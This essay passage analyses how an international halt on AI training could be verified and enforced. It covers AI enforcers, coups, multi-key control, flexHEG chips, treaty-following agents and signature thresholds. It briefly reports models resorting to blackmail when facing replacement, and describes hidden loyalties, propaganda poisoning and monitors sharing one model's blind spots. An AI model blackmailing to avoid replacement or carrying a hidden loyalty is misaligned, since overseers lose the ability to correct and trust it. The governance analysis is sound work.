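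A factory that makes CFC-11 also cannot avoid leaving evidence. The gas has no natural source, it spreads around the world, and instruments can detect a change of one part in a trillion from thousands of kilometres away. A training run uses electricity and gives off heat, but so does an aluminium smelter or a lawful data centre, and the finished model is a file that leaves no trace in the air. The plans for a halt therefore rely on chip records, intelligence and informants. Separate American and Chinese verification would be less reassuring than two networks measuring CFC-11, because each government could hide chips from the other but could not hide a large and lasting source of the gas.

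The biggest difference is the time available to correct a breach. CFC-11 stays in the air for about 50 years, and natural processes remove 2% of it each year, according to the Associated Press (2018). Its concentration therefore kept falling during the violation, but more slowly. The extra 13,000 tonnes a year were less than 4% of the world's peak emissions in the late 1980s. Montzka and his colleagues estimated in 2021 that, if the decline in emissions lasted, the illegal production would add less than 2.5% to the chlorine in the atmosphere. The ozone layer could withstand a violation that went on for more than five years before anyone published the evidence. In that time the warehouse with two thousand chips could have completed over 300 forbidden training runs, and a single run might have been enough to cause the harm the halt was meant to prevent.

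Designers of a halt could still copy part of the arrangement by giving outsiders something to measure. Chip makers could publish how many chips they sell in each country, and grid operators could publish the electricity use of their largest customers, so that universities and campaigners could look for undeclared data centres. These outsiders would sometimes make false accusations. But they would be hard to influence, because a government that wanted to hide a site would not know in advance who was looking for it.

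## When an AI system does the enforcing: who can give it orders

People enforced every regime described so far. Chinese officials closed the foam factories, banks froze Kadi's accounts, and soldiers would have had to fight any war the Security Council approved. All of them could have refused. A halt on AI might instead be enforced by an AI system, which could watch power lines and chip sales, disable computers remotely and perhaps direct drones. If a company or government had imposed the halt through a pivotal act, such a system would already exist. Whoever could give it orders would then have the power to enforce the halt, whatever the treaty said.

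### People who can refuse

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power from Mikhail Gorbachev. They wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament building, where their opponents had gathered. The unit's officers refused, although no constitution gave them a veto, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Refusing an order often fails to stop it. In May 1989 General Xu Qinxian declined to lead China's 38th Army against protesters in Beijing. His superiors replaced him, the army went in anyway, and a military court sent him to prison. But a leader who needs thousands of people to cooperate can't be sure how many will stall, leak the plan or walk away. Courts have no soldiers, so they rely on that uncertainty. A president obeys them partly because his own staff might side with the judges.

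*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that advanced AI could remove this obstacle. Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal only to them. A developer could also give a system a hidden loyalty that tests would miss and that would spread to every agency using the system. Or a few people could have exclusive access to the most capable systems and use them to plan, hack, persuade and design weapons.

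A halt would deliberately create exclusive access, since it would stop everyone except the enforcer from having a more capable system. Davidson and colleagues recommend sharing advanced systems among several independent parties as one remedy. Handing out copies would defeat the halt's purpose, so the parties would have to share command of one system.

*Treaty-Following AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law and AI, gives reasons to expect AI agents to resist orders less than human agents would. An AI agent that is loyal to its government and indifferent to the law has no moral objections, no career to protect, and no need to fear prosecution abroad. It is also less likely to go to the press. The paper cites experiments in which people delegated tasks and hinted that they wanted the agent to cheat. Machine agents complied much more often than human agents did.

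There are two good objections to the coup argument. The first is that AI developers have often been only months apart, so exclusive access might not last long enough to matter. That is reassuring under ordinary competition, but a halt would keep rivals from catching up. The second is that developers could train an AI system to refuse unlawful orders more dependably than soldiers do, and it has no family to threaten. This may be true of a given version of the system, but someone who controls the software can change every copy with one update, whereas a general has to win over his soldiers one by one.

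For at least some years, people would also still repair the data centres and supply the electricity, and they could go on strike. This is a real check, though technicians may not learn what the system has done until afterwards.

One commenter on *AI-Enabled Coups* argued that anyone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI and cannot easily use people to control it at the same time. A coup by a human could therefore make it easy for the system to take power for itself. The commenter also granted that if an AI won control of a country and handed it to its user, that would be some evidence that it follows orders.

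### How one administrator can cancel a treaty

Suppose a treaty gives monitoring to an inspectorate, adjudication to a tribunal and enforcement to a commission that runs an AI system. The system may disable a data centre only after the tribunal has ruled. But the commission's engineers hold the only administrator account, so they can tell the system to act without a ruling or install a version that doesn't check for one. They could also send it a forged ruling. The commission is therefore a single authority in practice, despite the treaty's functional separation.

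In an agency staffed by people, dozens of employees would handle the same order, and one of them might ask to see the ruling. The AI system would check for a ruling only if its makers had built it to do so.

A body with sole control of the off switch cannot send the system against anyone, but it can stop the system from acting, so it has a veto even if the treaty gives it no vote. The state that hosts the system's data centre has much the same power, because it can cut the electricity. The off switches that MSADS would give to a minority of states work only if the system cannot move to computers that lack them.

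The treaty has to divide control over the AI system's instructions, updates and shutdown, and over the channel through which it receives rulings. If one body controls any of these alone, its place in the legal structure matters much less.

### Keys that several parties hold

Cryptographers solved part of this problem in 1979, when Adi Shamir published a way to split a secret among *n* people so that any *k* of them can recover it and fewer than *k* learn nothing about it. For *k* = 2, the secret is the height at which a straight line crosses the vertical axis. If the secret is 7, the line might be *y* = 7 + 3*x*, and three key-holders would receive the points (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two points determine the line and reveal the 7, but someone with only one point could draw a line through it to any secret. Real systems use arithmetic in which the numbers wrap around, and a *k* above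 2 requires a curve instead of a line.

Once the holders have put the secret together, whoever has it can use it alone, so for repeated orders it is better to give each holder a separate key and have the system act only on an order that carries *k* valid signatures. Engineers have used both methods for decades. At ICANN, the organisation that manages internet names, a master key protects the address system. To use it, at least three of seven officers must bring physical keys to a secure site and unlock the boxes that hold the smart cards for activating it. The cryptography is mature, but those officers approve routine operations that they all want to succeed. Nobody has tested such a scheme among hostile governments deciding whether to use force.

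Under the well-established two-person rule for nuclear weapons, two officers in an American missile launch centre must turn their switches together, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both. Normally a second crew in another centre must do the same. The rule guards against a rogue officer but not against a rogue president, who can order a launch without anyone's agreement. In 1973 Major Harold Hering, who was training for launch duty, asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off missile duty and later discharged him. Similarly, requiring two people to act together to enforce a halt gives little protection if one person decides when both must act.

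Signatures are useful only if the machine checking them counts them correctly. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to build the check into AI chips, called flexHEG. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency commissioned the series that includes this paper. The main parts of flexHEG are a "guarantee processor" that checks what the AI chip does and a secure enclosure that protects the hardware from tampering. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) discusses both in detail.

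*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Aarne and Petrie, 2025) explains how states could share control of such chips. The chips would accept new rules only if all the approving states, or a large enough fraction of them, signed the update. If an enforcing AI system could run only on chips like these, no single government could update it.

Rival states would also have to trust the hardware. Two blocs could each build their own guarantee processor, and the chip would lock unless the two processors' outputs matched. Aarne and Petrie suggest this might raise the cost of security from about 5% to 10% of the chip's cost. Other countries could trust the result as long as the blocs did not collude. Both blocs would still need to trust the enclosure, or put one enclosure inside another.

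This technology is much less mature than the cryptography. Commercial security modules exist, but Aarne and Petrie think most would not withstand a determined state, and physical protection is harder to verify than software. Inspections can also miss small numbers of compromised devices. If inspectors take apart one device in a thousand, they have a 63% chance of finding at least one compromised device when there are 1,000, but only a 1% chance when there are ten. Ten devices would be too few for a large training run, though even one might be enough to steal a powerful model.

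### A system that refuses orders

Dividing the keys does not help if enough key-holders agree to do something the treaty forbids. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that generally obey their government but refuse any action that would breach a chosen treaty. The proposal covers agents that do many kinds of government work, which could include enforcing a halt. An enforcing system built this way would restore some of the protection lost when AI replaced soldiers, who could refuse orders.

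Before acting, the agent would look for provisions its plan might breach, compare plausible readings of them, and consult any rulings by a body the treaty set up. It would then estimate the risk of a breach and refuse if the risk was too high.

That makes the interpreter very powerful. MIRI's drafts let a state use force on "credible evidence" of a forbidden project. If the United States ran the enforcing system, the system might accept weak evidence against China. This could happen without any hidden loyalty, because current training methods tend to produce models that give users the answers they want. *Treaty-Following AI* concedes that governments would probably want agents that favour their side when several readings are defensible. Two systems following the same treaty could then disagree about whether a particular warehouse violates it.

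The paper's alternative is a human tribunal whose rulings the agents must follow. The tribunal could also decide hypothetical cases in advance, such as whether an undeclared data centre that only runs existing models counts as a violation. This is the better option for a halt, because the parties can question human judges and replace them. But a state could block appointments to the tribunal, which is how the WTO's appeal court was emptied, and the system would then have to fall back on its own reading of the treaty or stop. The treaty should say which, and the answer could differ by action. For example, without a tribunal, the system could keep chips locked but refuse to use force.

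Someone could also corrupt what the system reads. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a network of websites that published up to 10,000 pro-Russian articles a day, probably to influence AI models. In later tests, leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims at least a third of the time. A state could publish misleading commentary on a treaty in the same way. Restricting the system to an authenticated set of rulings would block much of this, but whoever controlled that set would have some control over the system.

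The paper acknowledges that today's agents are too brittle and unreliable for the job. They can write good legal arguments. Anonymous AI-written submissions to a 2025 international law competition got average to superior scores, though the judges found the substantive analysis weak. In other experiments, models correctly described how to identify customary international law but had not used that method to reach their answers. This is a serious defect in an enforcer, because a government that loses its chips is entitled to know the real reason.

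Teaching a powerful system to refuse orders also carries a risk, because a system that believed the treaty required it to keep enforcing might resist a shutdown. In tests that the paper cites, leading models sometimes resorted to blackmail when they faced replacement, even when instructed not to. The system should therefore be allowed to refuse to take an action, but never to refuse an order to stop.

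### Setting the thresholds

The decisions in a halt do not all deserve the same threshold. The table gives one possible arrangement for seven key-holders.

| Decision | Signatures needed | Refusals that block it | If the key-holders do not agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop a suspect site for fourteen days | 2 | 6 | The site keeps running |
| Keep it shut or seize its chips | 4 | 4 | It reopens after fourteen days |
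| Use force | 5 | 3 | No force |
| Switch off the enforcing system | 3 | 5 | It stays on |
| Update the system or replace a key-holder | 6 | 2 | Nothing changes |
| Lift the halt | 6 | 2 | The halt continues |

The two middle columns always add up to eight, one more than the number of key-holders, so a threshold that makes abuse harder also makes blocking easier. A low threshold suits the short stop because a mistake delays the owner by only two weeks. Using force and lifting the halt need high thresholds because nobody can undo a death or the training of a superintelligence.

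Any second stop at the same site should require four signatures. If the rule only barred a pair from renewing its own short stop, three allied key-holders could form three different pairs and keep an innocent site shut for 42 days.

A high threshold also does little if fewer key-holders can get the same result another way. If an update took only four signatures, four key-holders could get around the six-signature rule for lifting the halt by installing a version that ignored the limit on training. Three key-holders could also end enforcement by using the off switch. To prevent this, the locks on the chips would have to work without the AI system. Switching the system off would then end its use of force and its surveillance, but declared chips would stay under the halt.

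Aarne and Petrie suggest a way to build in that default. Each set of rules would expire after a period such as three months, and chips without a valid update would lock. This suits a halt well for research chips, because research stops if the approvers disagree. But locking the chips that run hospitals would be a disaster, and any one approver could extract concessions by threatening to block an update. Aarne and Petrie discuss letting expired chips fall back on a basic set of rules that allows ordinary use, but say this would be very hard to build in early versions.

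The approvers could instead extend the old rules, but they would need to settle how many signatures an extension requires. If one signature were enough, a state could agree to stricter rules in public and secretly extend the old ones for its own data centres. If an extension required two signatures out of three, any two approvers could threaten the third with a shutdown.

Great powers may reject thresholds like those in the table. Aarne and Petrie expect each major state to insist on a veto, because without one the others could write rules that throttle its chips. If the United States and China each had a veto on every row, the table would match MIRI's November draft. A compromise could allow vetoes on force, updates and lifting the halt, but not on the fourteen-day stop. China could then delay the final outcome in the warehouse case but could not keep the training run going in the meantime.

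### Replacing a key-holder, and leaving

Keys can get lost, and governments can fall. Under the table's rules, losing two keys would leave five, too few to ever update the system or lift the halt. Each holder should therefore register a successor in advance. This will not settle every case, because two governments may claim the same key. For example, the government in Taipei held China's seat at the UN until 1971, more than twenty years after it lost the mainland.

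Replacing a key-holder should require as many signatures as any other decision. If four signatures were enough, four key-holders could replace the other three with allies and then control all seven keys. If six are required, the other key-holders can remove one rogue holder if they all agree, but they cannot remove two who protect each other.

When a member withdraws, the system should stop accepting that member's key, and the treaty has to specify whether the thresholds change. If they stay the same, the six remaining members must all agree to lift the halt. If each threshold falls by one, a group of four that wants to use force can reach the lower threshold by driving a member out. Keeping the thresholds the same until the members fill the seat is safer, because it makes both lifting the halt and using force harder.

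A country that withdraws its key does not free its existing chips, because it cannot rewrite their rules alone. A country that makes its own chips could leave gradually by producing unrestricted ones, which would give the others time to react. Aarne and Petrie worry more about a state that secretly learns to break the locks. It could free its own chips and then refuse to sign any update that would release everyone else's, leaving the honest states bound by rules it had escaped. They think an agreement that only verifies compliance may be more stable, because the other states can respond as soon as they detect a violation.

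They also estimate when a state would want to break out. Suppose winning the AI race is worth 1.5 times as much to it as the present balance of power, losing is worth nothing, and the first to defect wins 75% of the time. Defecting is then worth 0.75 × 1.5, or 1.125, compared with 1 for staying. A risk of about 11% that the race destroys everything cancels that advantage. The calculation depends on leaders believing in the risk, and those who don't have the most reason to break the locks.

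### When the monitor, the judge and the enforcer are the same model

Separate bodies could each hold their own keys and still use the same AI model. The inspectorate might use it to read satellite images, the tribunal to summarise evidence and the commission to plan enforcement. This would expose them to an unusually complete common-cause failure, because copies of a model have the same blind spots. If a forged set of electricity records fools each body 5% of the time and the bodies err independently, the forgery gets past all three about once in 8,000 attempts. If all three use the same model to check the records, it could get past them once in twenty.

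A hidden loyalty would be worse, since whoever the model was secretly loyal to would control all three steps without capturing any officials. A fault in the model could also disable all three steps at once, so that no action is taken against real violators.

Davidson and colleagues recommend buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. This helps, but different companies train their models on much of the same internet text, so propaganda aimed at one model can reach the others. Letting the models confer may not solve this problem. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which models often dropped correct answers after reading their peers' reasoning, even when the more competent models were in the majority. Each body's model should therefore reach its own conclusion before it sees the others'.

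The halt would make it hard to restore variety among the enforcing models. If, after ten years, investigators found a hidden loyalty in one of three models, nobody could lawfully train a replacement above the limit without an exemption. The founders would therefore need to choose several models from different developers before the halt began, and keep spares.

The tribunal is the best place to keep people, because they would have time to work. AI systems could flag the warehouse within minutes, and two key-holders could stop the run the same day. The judges would then have the fourteen days of the stop to hear the owner and examine the evidence. They need inspectors who can go into the building and count the chips, because if they read only the AI system's summary, they will mostly repeat its mistakes.
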